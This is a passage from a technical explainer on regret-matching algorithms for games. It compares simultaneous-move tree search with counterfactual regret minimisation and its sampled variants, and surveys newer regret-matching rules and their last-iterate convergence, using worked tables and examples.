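Lisý and colleagues compared the two methods on random games with payoffs between 0 and 1, using regret matching with exploration rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Both methods came close to equilibrium. Passing averages up the tree was slightly slower in every case, and the difference grew with depth.

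They also searched for the hardest games among those with two rounds, two actions per player and payoffs of 0, 0.5 or 1. For each method, they picked the game with the highest average exploitability after 1,000 iterations at γ = 0.05. Games that were hard for one method were generally hard for the other. They also looked for a game in which averages did better, but found none where the advantage persisted with enough runs.

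After a million iterations, both versions of regret matching had settled at an exploitability of 0.0119 in one of the two hardest games and 0.0367 in the other. These are exactly the values for an optimal player who makes a uniformly random move 5% of the time. The players had therefore learned the optimal strategy, and all the remaining error came from the exploration that Lisý and colleagues had left in the strategies they evaluated. Subtracting the exploration, as the previous section describes, would have removed this error. The theory for averages bounds player 1's exploitability in these games at D(D + 1)γ = 0.3.

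Kovařík and Lisý later repeated the comparison with SM-MCTS-A and removed exploration from the final strategies. SM-MCTS and SM-MCTS-A seemed to end equally close to equilibrium, whatever the selection rule and exploration rate. With Exp3, averaging could require ten times as many iterations in Anti and was also clearly slower in Oshi-Zumo. With regret matching, the slowdown was much smaller, and outside Anti the two versions were almost equally fast.

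The final errors were again much smaller than the bounds. The two players' combined exploitability was always less than twice the exploration rate times the highest payoff, although most of the games had five rounds. In random games with six rounds, SM-MCTS with Exp3 and an exploration rate of 0.2 ended with an average exploitability of about 0.25. Kovařík and Lisý therefore recommend ordinary SM-MCTS in practice, even though SM-MCTS-A has the stronger guarantee. The choice matters less for regret matching because averaging slows it so little.

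### Why errors can still grow with depth

Some dependence on depth is unavoidable if the players explore at a constant rate. Kovařík and Lisý show this with a one-player game that has up to D decisions. At each step except the last, the player can take a payoff, continue, or choose a bad action that pays 0. At the last step, the player chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0. The best strategy is to continue to the end and collect 1.

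Suppose there are three steps and the exploration rate is 0.1. At the last step, the player picks the bad action 5% of the time, so reaching this step is worth 0.95. If the second step offers slightly more than 0.95, the player learns to take it. Exploration there reduces the value of reaching the second step to about 0.918. If the first step offers slightly more than that, the player takes it immediately.

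Removing exploration from the final strategy does not help much, because the player still takes 0.918 instead of 1. The mistake is in what the player learned about the later steps. For small exploration rates, the loss is about Dγ/3, so it grows in proportion to depth. Kovařík and Lisý say they found other examples, using non-standard selection rules, with an error of 2Dε even after removing exploration. They suspect the true worst case is also proportional to D, which would make the bounds in the table far too high for deep trees, but they leave this as an open problem.

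### How long convergence takes

The theorems above describe only the limit. In a 2015 version of their paper, Kovařík and Lisý also give a finite-time bound for SM-MCTS-A. With high probability, the average strategies form a 4D(D + 1)ε-equilibrium from iteration T₀ onwards, where

T₀ = 16^(D−1) ε^(−(D−1)) (b/γ)^(D(D−1)/2) log(2|H| − 2) T_A.

Here b is the largest number of actions at any node, |H| is the number of states in which the players choose, and T_A is the number of rounds after which the selection rule's average regret at a single node stays below ε.

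The bound is enormous even for small games. With three rounds, two actions per player and ε = γ = 0.01, it guarantees a 0.48-equilibrium after about 75 trillion × T_A iterations. It is this large partly because the proof relies on exploration alone to reach every node often enough, whereas an actual search visits promising nodes far more often. For regret matching based only on a player's own payoffs, the bound gives no definite number, because the standard proof provides no explicit T_A. Kovařík and Lisý left the theorem out of the later version of the paper and listed a practically useful bound on the speed of convergence as an open problem.

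Becker and Sunberg's 2026 analysis of search with neural networks still relies on the theorem about the limit. They start the regrets at each node from a network's estimates and prove that any fixed starting values lose their influence as the search continues. The limiting error is therefore still 2D(D + 1)γ for payoffs between 0 and 1. They also bound the error of the values the network learns over repeated rounds of training, but this assumes that every search runs long enough for its root value to be accurate to within about Dγ times the payoff range. They do not say how many iterations that takes, and their experiments used only 50 per search.

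## How the method compares with counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) also uses regret matching at every decision in a game tree, but it weights the regrets differently from the searches described so far. This weighting makes it possible to prove that CFR's average strategies approach an equilibrium, with a known bound on the number of iterations. Ordinary simultaneous-move tree search lacks such a proof. The proof for CFR also covers games in which players cannot see everything that has happened. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the algorithm and applied it to poker.

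### Simultaneous moves as hidden moves

CFR works on games in which players move one at a time but may not know each other's moves or cards. A history is the full sequence of moves and chance events so far. An information set is a group of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player must use the same strategy in all of them. In poker, for example, a player who holds two kings before any betting is in the same information set whatever cards the opponent has.

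A simultaneous move fits this format if one player moves first in secret. Bošanský and colleagues describe the first player writing a move on a piece of paper and placing it face down before the second player responds. In rock, paper, scissors, the second player's information set then contains three histories, one for each move the first player might have written. In a longer game, the players turn the paper over before the next round. Each state of a simultaneous-move game therefore becomes two information sets, one for each player.

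### Counterfactual value and counterfactual regret

The probability of reaching a history h is the product of the probabilities of all the choices that lead to it. For a given player, CFR splits this product into two factors. The factor π_own(h) is the product of the probabilities of that player's own moves, and π_opp(h) is the product of the probabilities of the opponent's moves and the chance events.

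The counterfactual value of an information set I is

v(I) = Σ π_opp(h) u(h),

where the sum runs over the histories h in I, and u(h) is the player's expected payoff from h onwards if both players follow their current strategies. Let v(I, a) be the same sum if the player chooses action a at I and follows the current strategy afterwards. The counterfactual regret for a is then

r(I, a) = v(I, a) − v(I).

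In CFR, "counterfactual" has a narrower meaning than in everyday language, where it would describe any payoff a player would have received from another move, and so would fit every regret in this subject. The narrower meaning comes from leaving out π_own, so that an information set's value is calculated as if the player had done everything possible to reach it, while the opponent and chance behaved as they actually did.

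### One iteration

Suppose two players first decide simultaneously whether to enter. If both enter, they play the 2×2 game from the earlier sections; otherwise the payoff is 0. In the current iteration, the row player enters with probability 0.5 and the column player with probability 0.2. In the 2×2 game, both players choose each action with probability 0.5, which gives the row player an expected payoff of 0.25 in that game.

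CFR goes through the whole tree. On the way down it calculates the reach probabilities, and on the way back up it calculates the expected payoffs and updates the regrets:

| Decision | Regrets before weighting | Sum of π_opp | Counterfactual regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: enter, stay out | (0.025, −0.025) | 1 | (0.025, −0.025) |
| Column: enter, stay out | (−0.1, 0.025) | 1 | (−0.1, 0.025) |
| Row: Top, Bottom | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.2 | (0.05, −0.05) |
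| Column: Left, Right | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | (−0.125, 0.125) |

In the 2×2 game, CFR weights each player's regrets by the probability that the other player enters, which is 0.2 for the row player's regrets and 0.5 for the column player's. CFR adds the numbers in the last column to the cumulative regrets, and regret matching turns the totals into the next strategies.

The average strategy needs weights too, but these use the player's own probabilities:

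average probability of a at I = Σ π_own(I) x(I, a) / Σ π_own(I).

The sums run over the iterations, and x(I, a) is the probability of a in each iteration. The row player's even mix gets a weight of 0.5 in this iteration. If the row player enters with certainty in a later iteration, the strategy from that iteration gets twice the weight.

The players do not need to explore, because CFR calculates the value of every action, even if nobody chooses it. CFR can also skip a player's updates wherever π_opp is zero. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues (2009) found in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* that, in a version of noughts and crosses with delayed information about moves, this reduced the work from 142 million nodes in the first iteration to as few as 5 million in later ones.

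Because of the zero weights, the player gets no regret in the 2×2 game if the opponent never enters it, and may keep a bad strategy there. The overall result can still be a Nash equilibrium, but it need not be an equilibrium from every state onwards. The theorem for search with averages does guarantee this stronger property.

### From local regret to the whole game

A player's overall regret compares the payoffs received with those of the best fixed strategy for the entire game. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that

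average overall regret ≤ Σ R⁺(I),

where the sum runs over the player's information sets. R⁺(I) is the largest average counterfactual regret of any action at I, or zero if that is negative.

The proof works upwards from the last decisions. If a player may change their strategy at information set I and at all later decisions, the possible gain has two parts. The first is the counterfactual regret at I, which is the gain from choosing a different action there and then continuing as before. The second is the gain from playing better at the information sets that follow.

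These parts add up without correction because the weights leave out the player's own probabilities. If the player chooses a at I, the weight of each following information set depends only on what the opponent and chance do. The best total gain is therefore at most the regret at I plus the best gains at the information sets that follow. Repeating this step up to the start of the game gives the theorem.

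The proof assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Different actions therefore lead to different later information sets, so the sum counts each set only once.

Regret matching makes every term of the sum small. The weights at an information set add up to at most 1, so the regrets stay within the payoff range Δ, and the proof for matrix games applies at each information set separately. If the player has N information sets with at most |A| actions each, then

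average overall regret ≤ ΔN√|A| / √T

after T iterations. Low overall regret for both players implies that their average strategies are close to equilibrium, as in a matrix game. Unlike the limiting error of search with a constant exploration rate, this bound falls to zero.

According to the bound, a game with twice as many information sets could require four times as many iterations. In simplified versions of poker, Zinkevich and colleagues found that the number of iterations grew only in proportion to the number of information sets. Their largest version had 1.65 trillion states and 57 million information sets. After 2 billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a variant of CFR that sampled the cards reached an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths.

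Lanctot and colleagues later replaced N in the bound with a number that depends on the game's structure and lies between √N and N. For a seven-card version of Goofspiel with 3.3 million information sets in total, this number is about 90,000.

### Where CFR and tree search part ways

In a single matrix game, CFR with regret matching is the same as ordinary regret matching. The player who moves first has one information set containing one history, with nothing before it, so π_opp is 1. The counterfactual value of action a is therefore its expected payoff against the opponent's strategy, u(a, y).

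The second player's information set contains one history for each action a of the first player, weighted by the probability x(a) of that action. Summing the payoffs with these weights gives the expected payoff against the first player's strategy x. Both players therefore have the same regrets as in the one-shot game. Each player's own reach probability at their decision is 1, so the average strategies are also the same.

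In a tree, the weights make a difference. SM-MCTS updates a node only when both players' choices lead a simulation to it, which happens in 10% of simulations in the example above. CFR updates both players' regrets at the node in every iteration, with a weight of 0.2 for the row player and 0.5 for the column player. When a player avoids a node, SM-MCTS updates it less often, but that player's regrets in CFR are not affected.

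This difference is what defeats the counterexample in the previous section, where player 1 alternates between stopping and continuing to matching pennies. SM-MCTS finds no regret in matching pennies because it counts only the visits. CFR evaluates the next pair of coins in every iteration, including those in which player 1 stops:

| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
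| Player 1's coin | H | H | H | H | T | T | T | T |
| Player 2's coin | H | T | T | T | T | H | H | H |
| Match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 makes no choice before matching pennies, so player 1's regrets there always have a weight of 1. The coins match twice in eight iterations. If player 1 had always shown heads, they would have matched four times. Player 1 therefore has a regret of 2, or 1/4 per iteration, which is the difference between the game's value of 1/2 and player 1's average payoff of 1/4. Regret matching would reduce the regret per iteration to zero, so the pattern could not continue.

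Kovařík and Lisý give the same explanation. They note that versions of CFR that sample the tree also avoid the problem, even though these versions skip nodes too.

### Sampling with inverse-probability weights

Full CFR is slow because every iteration covers the whole tree. On the seven-card version of Goofspiel, which has 98 million histories, one iteration took Lanctot and colleagues 110 seconds. Their Monte Carlo CFR updates only part of the tree in each iteration. External sampling tries all of one player's actions but samples the opponent's moves and the chance events. Outcome sampling plays through the game once per iteration, like a simulation in tree search. An iteration took 150 milliseconds with external sampling and 150 microseconds with outcome sampling.

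To make up for the parts it skips, Monte Carlo CFR divides each result by its probability of being in the sample. If outcome sampling reaches the ending z with probability q(z), and z passes through history h in information set I, the estimated counterfactual value is

π_opp(h) π(h, z) u(z) / q(z).

Here u(z) is the payoff and π(h, z) is the probability of going from h to z under the current strategies. If z does not pass through I, the estimate is zero. As in Exp3, the division makes the estimate correct on average. In the counterexample, each visit to matching pennies would count for more when player 1 was less likely to continue, compensating for the iterations that skipped it.

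The weights can become very large. If both players draw their moves from their current strategies without extra exploration, the probabilities of the opponent's moves, the chance events and the player's own later moves cancel. The weight is then one divided by the probability of all the player's own moves up to and including the current one. If the player has two equally likely actions at each of ten stages, the weight grows from 2 at the first stage to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 at the last.

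If a sample reaches this last stage and pays 1, the regret for the chosen action rises by 1,024 × (1 − 1/2) = 512, and the regret for the other action falls by 512. Suppose every game pays 1 whatever the players do, so the true regrets are zero, and the opponent's moves always leave the player free to reach this node. As long as the player chooses evenly, one iteration in 512 still moves each regret up or down by 512. The variance per iteration is 512, compared with 1 at the first stage, so estimating the average regret equally well takes 512 times as many iterations.

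Large weights are a problem because they change with the player's strategy. If they were all the same size, they would do no harm, since regret matching depends only on the ratios between regrets. But if the player later learns to reach the node with probability 1/2, a payoff of 1 changes the regrets by only 2 per visit when the two actions there are equally likely, so one early sample has as much influence as 256 later ones.

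Sampling can still be worthwhile. In the Goofspiel experiment, both sampled methods brought the players' combined exploitability below 0.5 after visiting a few million nodes, while full CFR visited 2.5 billion. But in the noughts-and-crosses variant, outcome sampling was slower than full CFR.

*Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Schmid, Burch and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that reduces the variance by using baselines, which are estimates of each action's value. The method applies the large weight only to the difference between the result and the baseline. In the game where the payoff is always 1, a baseline of 1 would remove the noise. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) describes ESCHER, which avoids the inverse-probability weights by using a learned estimate of each history's value and a fixed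 sampling strategy for the player whose regrets it updates.

### Online outcome sampling for simultaneous moves

Simultaneous-move online outcome sampling (SM-OOS) turns Monte Carlo CFR into a tree search. Like SM-MCTS, it starts from the current state, adds nodes gradually and uses rollouts. Lisý's *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Imperfect-Information Games* (2014) gives an early version, which Bošanský and colleagues simplified in 2016.

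Only one player's regrets change in each iteration, and the players take turns. If it is player 1's turn, an iteration of the 2016 version works as follows:

1. At each node, player 1 explores with probability ε and otherwise uses the regret-matching strategy x. Let x′(a) be the resulting probability of action a. Player 2 uses their own regret-matching strategy without exploration.
2. At the end of the game, the program obtains player 1's payoff u.
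3. On the way back up, it multiplies u by x/x′ for each of player 1's moves below the current node. Call the result W.
4. At the current node, where player 1 chose a, the regret for a rises by W(1 − x(a))/x′(a), and the regret for every other action falls by Wx(a)/x′(a).
5. The program adds player 2's strategy at the node to player 2's strategy sum.

Because player 2 does not explore, the program needs to correct only for player 1's exploration. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) uses the same arrangement to train neural networks.

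Without exploration, x and x′ are equal, so W is u. The regret for the chosen action rises by u/x(a) − u, and the regrets for the other actions fall by u. The version of regret matching that uses only a player's own payoffs makes the same update. The two methods differ only in taking turns and in how they treat exploration.

That difference matters in the one-player game from the previous section. Ordinary search explores the bad action 5% of the time, so it values the last step at 0.95 instead of 1. SM-OOS multiplies the result of the bad action by 0/0.05 = 0 and the result of the good action by 1/0.95, so the average is 0.95 × 1/0.95 = 1, the correct value.

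The correction adds noise in long games. Bošanský and colleagues found that SM-OOS usually converged fastest with ε = 0.6, whereas regret matching in SM-MCTS did best with 0.1. At ε = 0.6, a player who has settled on one of two actions at each stage chooses it with probability 0.7. If nine stages remain below a node, only 4% of samples contain no exploratory mistake. The correction multiplies the payoffs of these samples by about 25 and counts all the others as zero.

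Bošanský and colleagues state that SM-OOS reaches an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − p after a number of iterations proportional to

|A| |S|² Δ² / (p δ² ε²).

In this formula, ε is the equilibrium error rather than the exploration rate, |S| is the number of states, and δ is the smallest probability of sampling any ending. The factor 1/δ² makes the bound very large. With ten stages, two actions per player and equally likely endings, δ is about one in a million, so 1/δ² is about a trillion.

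Their proof has a gap because it relies on SM-OOS making exactly the same updates as outcome sampling, which is true only at the root. Below the root, the 2016 version does not divide by the updating player's probability of reaching the node. Omitting this division lowers the variance, and Bošanský and colleagues report that it improves convergence and play. But it also gives a node more weight in iterations when the player is more likely to reach it, and the counterexample relies on this kind of dependence. The omission would be harmless if the player's probability of reaching the node converged, but the proof does not show that it does. Lisý's version keeps the division, so it makes the updates that the theorem for outcome sampling requires, but its weights are larger.

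### Side by side

The table compares SM-OOS with a version of SM-MCTS that uses regret matching and a table of joint actions. One player has m actions and the other has n.

| | SM-MCTS with regret matching | SM-OOS |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored at each node** | m + n regrets, m + n strategy sums, m × n average results | m + n regrets, m + n strategy sums |
| **Who updates** | Both players in every iteration | One player's regrets and the other's strategy sum, in turn |
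| **Weighting** | None; compares the latest result with stored averages | Inverse of the chosen action's probability, with a correction for later exploration; the 2014 version also divides by the probability of reaching the node |
| **Main source of error** | Bias from outdated averages and from exploration lower down | High variance |
| **Guarantee** | None for ordinary search; approximate equilibrium in the limit if nodes pass up averages | Equilibrium, with a bound on the number of iterations; the proof has a gap for the 2016 version |
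| **Time per node visited** | Proportional to the number of actions | Proportional to the number of actions |

Kovařík and Lisý advise against using counterfactual values in games that do not need them, because calculating them requires either a full pass through the tree or noisy weights. Simultaneous-move games do not need them if the players see each other's moves after every round. The value of a state then depends only on what can happen after it, so a search can start there and ignore how the players reached it.

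### When hidden information makes CFR necessary

If information stays hidden, the value of a decision can depend on the opponent's strategy earlier in the game. Suppose player 1 is equally likely to receive a strong or a weak hand, always bets a strong hand, and bets a weak hand with probability b. After a bet, player 2 can fold and lose 1, or call, which loses 2 against a strong hand and wins 2 against a weak one.

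Player 2's information set contains two histories, one with a weight of 1/2 for the strong hand and one with a weight of b/2 for the weak hand. The counterfactual values are

call: −2 × 1/2 + 2 × b/2 = b − 1

fold: −1 × 1/2 − 1 × b/2 = −(1 + b)/2.

Folding is better if b is below 1/3, and calling is better if it is above. The value of player 2's choice therefore depends on how often player 1 bluffs, even though no decisions follow it. The proof for search with averages does not apply here, because it assumes that each node has a fixed value once the players below it have learned to play well. CFR can account for the dependence because the weight b/2 changes whenever player 1's strategy does.

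A small change to the rules can cause this problem. In the Goofspiel experiment by Lanctot and colleagues, the players learned who won each bid but not which card the opponent had played, so they had to guess the opponent's remaining cards from how the opponent was likely to have bid.

Like CFR, a linear program can solve such games, but Lanctot and colleagues wrote in 2009 that newer methods, including CFR, could handle games about 10,000 times larger. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* calls Monte Carlo CFR the most common sampling method for large games of this type. Superhuman poker programs used Monte Carlo CFR to calculate their basic strategies in advance.

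Searching during play is also harder with hidden information. The program cannot simply start from the current state, because it does not know which state that is, and the probability of each possible state depends on the opponent's earlier choices. Samples from the start of the game rarely reach the current situation. *Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling, 2015) develops a general form of online outcome sampling for these games. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý, 2018) uses Monte Carlo CFR to recalculate the strategy as the game goes on, and proves that the strategy's exploitability falls in proportion to one over the square root of the computation time.

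## Faster variants and convergence of the latest strategy

Under plain regret matching (RM), the row player in the 2×2 game was slow to return to Top after the column player switched to Left. Newer variants shorten such delays or add a forecast of the next round. They still choose actions in proportion to their positive regret totals, but compute those totals differently.

### Resetting negative totals

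Regret matching+ (RM+), which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, resets negative totals to zero after every round:

R(a) ← max(R(a) + g(a), 0),

where g(a) is the latest round's regret for action a. The table compares the two rules in the 2×2 game when both players update at the same time. Round 1 is an even mix under both. The probabilities are those of Top for the row player and Left for the column player.

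| Round | RM: Top, Left | RM: row's totals | RM: column's totals | RM+: Top, Left | RM+: row's totals | RM+: column's totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0 | (0.25, 1.75) | (−3.25, 0.25) | 1, 0 | (0.25, 2) | (0, 0.25) |
| 3 | 0.125, 0 | (−1.5, 2) | (−1.875, 0.25) | 0.111, 0 | (0, 2.22) | (1.44, 0.25) |
| 4 | 0, 0 | (−3.5, 2) | (0.125, 0.25) | 0, 0.85 | (2.26, 2.22) | (1.74, 0) |

In round 2, Left would have been 3 points worse than Right for the column player. RM carries this loss forward, so a good round for Left only raises its total regret from −3.25 to −1.875. RM+ resets the negative total to zero, so the same good round raises it to 1.44 and the column player mostly chooses Left in round 4. The row player then returns to a roughly even mix by round 5 under RM+, instead of round 8 under RM. After four rounds, the duality gap of the average strategies is 0.13 with RM+ and 0.56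 with RM.

The 1/√T bound on average regret still holds with the resets, because they can only make a total larger than the true regret and the cross term in the proof is still zero.

CFR+ is counterfactual regret minimisation with RM+ at each information set. The players update in turn, and the average strategy gives later rounds more weight. With linear weights, round 100 counts 100 times as much as round 1.

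Discounted regret matching, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2019, shrinks old totals instead of erasing them. After round t, the player multiplies positive totals by t^α/(t^α + 1) and negative totals by t^β/(t^β + 1). With α = 1.5, positive totals lose half their size after round 1 but only 3% after round 10. With β = 0, negative totals halve every round. RM and RM+ are extreme cases that never discount positive totals. RM also keeps negative totals in full, while RM+ resets them to zero.

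### Adding a forecast

An opponent who changes strategy gradually will probably play much the same way in the next round as in the last. Predictive RM+ uses this by counting the last round's regrets a second time. The next strategy is proportional to the positive part of

R(a) + g(a),

where R(a) already includes g(a). The extra g(a) affects only this one strategy and does not stay in the total. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm derived the rule in their 2020 work on Blackwell approachability.

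Half-prediction RM+ adds only g(a)/2. Nguyen and colleagues introduced it in November 2026 as a special case of a family that other researchers had proposed earlier that year.

Increasing-regret predictive RM+ (IR-PRM+), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, forecasts payoffs instead of regrets. If m(a) is the forecast payoff of action a, the next strategy is proportional to the positive part of

R(a) + m(a) − γ.

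The player chooses the number γ so that this positive part is exactly as long, as a vector, as R. After observing the true payoffs u(a), the player updates the totals to

R(a) ← max(R(a) + u(a) − γ − Σ x(b)(u(b) − m(b)), 0).

The forecast can be the last round's payoffs. The IREG-PRM+ version instead uses the payoffs against the strategy that the opponent's current totals imply, which requires evaluating the payoffs twice per round.

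In the 2×2 game, all these predictive rules choose the same strategies in the first two rounds and give the row player totals of (0.25, 2). They differ in round 3:

| Rule | Numbers that set the strategy | Probability of Top |
|---|---|---|
| RM | (0.25, 1.75) | 1/8 |
| RM+ | (0.25, 2) | 1/9 |
| Half-prediction RM+ | (0.25, 3) | 1/13 |
| Predictive RM+ | (0.25, 4) | 1/17 |
| IR-PRM+ with last payoffs | (0, 2.02) | 0 |

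Bottom would have earned 2 points more than Top in round 2, so a stronger forecast moves the row player further towards Bottom. The column player chooses Right again in round 3, so the forecast is correct here.

### Three ways to converge

Researchers study the convergence of the average strategies, the latest strategies, and the strategies from the round with the smallest duality gap so far. They call these average-iterate, last-iterate and best-iterate convergence. Even when the duality gap of the latest strategies goes to zero, the strategies could keep drifting among several equilibria, so convergence to a single equilibrium is a stronger result.

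In *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023) describe practical reasons why the latest strategy matters. Bad early strategies can slow the average strategy's improvement, and a program that represents its strategy as a neural network may have no way to average the outputs of many networks.

The next table shows what researchers have proved for matrix games in which players learn the exact payoff of every action each round. Where there is no proof, it gives test results.

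| Rule | Updates | Average | Best round | Latest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM | Simultaneous | 1/√T | No guarantee | Fails in some games |
| RM+ | Either | 1/√T | No guarantee | Cycles in tests |
| Predictive RM+ | Simultaneous | 1/√T | No guarantee | Cycles in tests |
| Predictive RM+ | Alternating | No guarantee | No guarantee | Converges in tests |
| Half-prediction RM+ | Simultaneous | 1/√T | No guarantee | Fails in a 4×4 game |
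| Half-prediction RM+ | Alternating | 1/T | 1/√T | Converges |
| IR-PRM+ | Either | 1/T | 1/√T | Converges |

### The limits of plain regret matching

A short calculation shows why the latest strategies fail to converge under plain RM. Suppose a game with value v has an equilibrium (x*, y*) in which both players use all their actions. Then x* earns the row player v against any strategy, and y* holds the row player to v. Let S be the row player's total payoff after T rounds. Averaging each player's regrets with the equilibrium probabilities as weights gives

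row player: Σ x*(a) R(a) = Tv − S

column player: Σ y*(b) R(b) = S − Tv.

The two sums always add up to zero, so the players cannot both have positive regret for all their actions. After round 4 of the example, the sums are 0.4 × (−3.5) + 0.6 × 2 = −0.2 and 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.2. In every round, at least one player therefore gives some action zero probability or uses the default strategy. In the 2×2 game, neither a pure strategy nor an even mix is close to (2/5, 3/5), so the latest pair of strategies never approaches the equilibrium.

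The average strategy converges, but probably no faster than the classical 1/√T bound. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* states that neither RM nor RM+ can beat this rate in zero-sum games. It cites *Regret Matching+* by Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023), which reports a rate measured for RM+ and predictive RM+ on one game, but this does not prove the claim for plain RM.

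A rough estimate for plain RM in the 2×2 game gives the same rate. Let N be the length of the row player's vector of positive regrets. As play cycles, this vector turns from pure Bottom to pure Top and back. Each step is at right angles to the vector and has a size that does not depend on N, so a cycle takes a number of rounds proportional to N. Each step also adds a roughly fixed amount to N², so N grows like √T and average regret falls like 1/√T.

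### A game on which RM+ cycles

With RM+, resets raise some totals, so the weighted regrets no longer have to cancel. The latest strategies can still fail to converge. Cai and colleagues tested this on a game in which each entry is what the row player pays the column player:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

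In the only equilibrium, the row player's probabilities are (1/12, 1/12, 5/6) and the column player's are (1/3, 5/12, 1/4). With simultaneous RM+, alternating RM+ and simultaneous predictive RM+, the latest strategies kept moving around the equilibrium, and their duality gap was still around 0.1 after 100,000 rounds. No earlier round had a much smaller gap, so keeping the best one would not have helped. With alternating predictive RM+, the gap fell to the limit of numerical precision within about 1,000 rounds.

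These experiments do not prove that the cycling continues forever. Cai and colleagues prove that RM+ converges if the game has a strict equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's. A strict equilibrium is always pure, so this result does not cover games whose equilibria are all mixed.

Farina and colleagues had earlier used the same matrix to show that the average strategy can converge slowly. Even with later rounds weighted more heavily in the average, the gap over the last million rounds shrank roughly like T^−0.497 with alternating RM+ and T^−0.496 with simultaneous predictive RM+.

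They trace the problem to small regret totals. If two actions each have a total of 100, adding 1 to the first hardly changes the probabilities, but if the totals are 0 and 1, it raises the first action's probability from 0 to 1/2. In one of their examples, a player's second action always has a payoff of 0, and the first has payoffs of −2, 1, −2, 2, −4, 4 and so on. The totals under RM+ become (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 2), (2, 2), (0, 4) and (4, 4), so the player alternates between an even mix and the second action. The payoffs grow, but for a given number of rounds, multiplying them all by a small constant keeps them within any fixed range without changing the strategies.

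The instability doesn't harm a player with small totals, because that player has little regret. It harms the opponent, whose next payoffs are hard to predict. In the 3×3 game with predictive RM+, one player's strategy jumped around while their regret stayed near zero. The other player's strategy hardly moved, but their regret grew roughly like √T.

Farina and colleagues proposed keeping the totals away from zero. With two of their methods, smooth predictive RM+ and extragradient RM+, the average strategies converge at a rate of 1/T. Cai and colleagues proved that the latest strategies also converge with both methods, and that restarting the methods at suitable moments makes the gap shrink exponentially. But both methods need a step size chosen to suit the payoffs, whereas the original rules have nothing to tune.

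### How IR-PRM+ achieves a rate of 1/T

IR-PRM+ avoids small totals without using a step size. A regret of a given size changes the direction of a long vector of totals less than that of a short one, so the vector's length acts as the inverse of a step size. In predictive RM+, the vector can get shorter, which makes the steps larger again. The number γ in IR-PRM+ prevents this.

Zhang and colleagues explain γ by imagining the player feeding the forecast into RM+ in many tiny portions. Each portion moves the vector at right angles to its current direction. As the portions shrink, the path approaches an arc of a circle, so the forecast changes the vector's direction but not its length. Finding γ takes time proportional to the number of actions, as does the rest of the update, but it still makes each round slower in practice.

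An October 2025 proof shows that the average strategies of IREG-PRM+ converge at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. It bounds each player's regret by a term that grows with the forecast errors, minus a term that grows with the player's own movement between the two strategies computed in a round. One player's forecast is wrong only because the other moves between these two strategies. The movement terms therefore offset the errors when the regrets are added, and the sum stays below a constant C. The duality gap of the average strategies is this sum divided by T, so it is at most C/T. Reducing this bound to a tenth takes ten times as many rounds, whereas the same reduction in a 1/√T bound takes a hundred times as many.

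C depends on the game, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it always stays below some polynomial in the number of actions. The best of T rounds has a gap of order 1/√T. Zhang and colleagues extend both results to CFR if the game has an equilibrium that reaches every decision point with positive probability. Many games have no such equilibrium, because good players avoid some positions entirely.

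In tests, the latest strategies seemed to converge linearly, meaning that the gap shrinks by a constant factor each round. The researchers could not explain this.

### Linear convergence of the latest strategy

In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (September 2026), Li and Huang explain this for matrix games. They show that the lengths of the players' vectors never decrease and stay below a finite bound, so the lengths approach a limit and the step size settles by itself. They then prove that the latest strategies of IREG-PRM+ converge to a single equilibrium in every matrix game, even one with several equilibria.

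Their linear rate also requires a unique equilibrium in which every unused action is strictly worse than the ones in use. Near this equilibrium, resets no longer affect the actions in use, and the update behaves almost like multiplication by a fixed matrix. The gap shrinks linearly if the step size settles below 1/σ, where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix formed by subtracting the value of the game from each payoff for the actions in use. This singular value is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. In the 2×2 game, subtracting 1/5 from every payoff gives σ = 2.6, so the step size must settle below about 0.38.

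Li and Huang do not prove that the step size always ends up small enough, but of their 216 random games, it did in all 184 where they could determine the limit numerically. The linear rate also does not cover the time the players take to get close to the equilibrium. Li and Huang cite a lower bound showing that no single last-iterate rate can hold in all games for a method that keeps all past regrets.

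In November, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) extended the analysis to the version of IR-PRM+ that uses the last round's payoffs as the forecast and so needs only one evaluation per round. The step size must now settle below 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 of the earlier limit if the players update simultaneously, and below 2/3 of it if they take turns. At best, the error shrinks by a factor of √2 per round near the equilibrium, so reducing it a millionfold takes about 40 rounds.

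In tests on 240 random games, the step size settled below the limit in all 163 that had a unique mixed equilibrium of the kind the theory covers. In 16 runs with alternating updates, it settled between the two limits. In runs restarted from that range, the strategies moved away from equilibrium under simultaneous updates and converged under alternating ones.

### Why alternating updates need a different proof

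With alternating updates, the row player changes strategy first and the column player responds to the new strategy in the same round. Programs have long used them because they are usually faster. But, as explained earlier, the players' payoffs then no longer cancel when their regrets are added.

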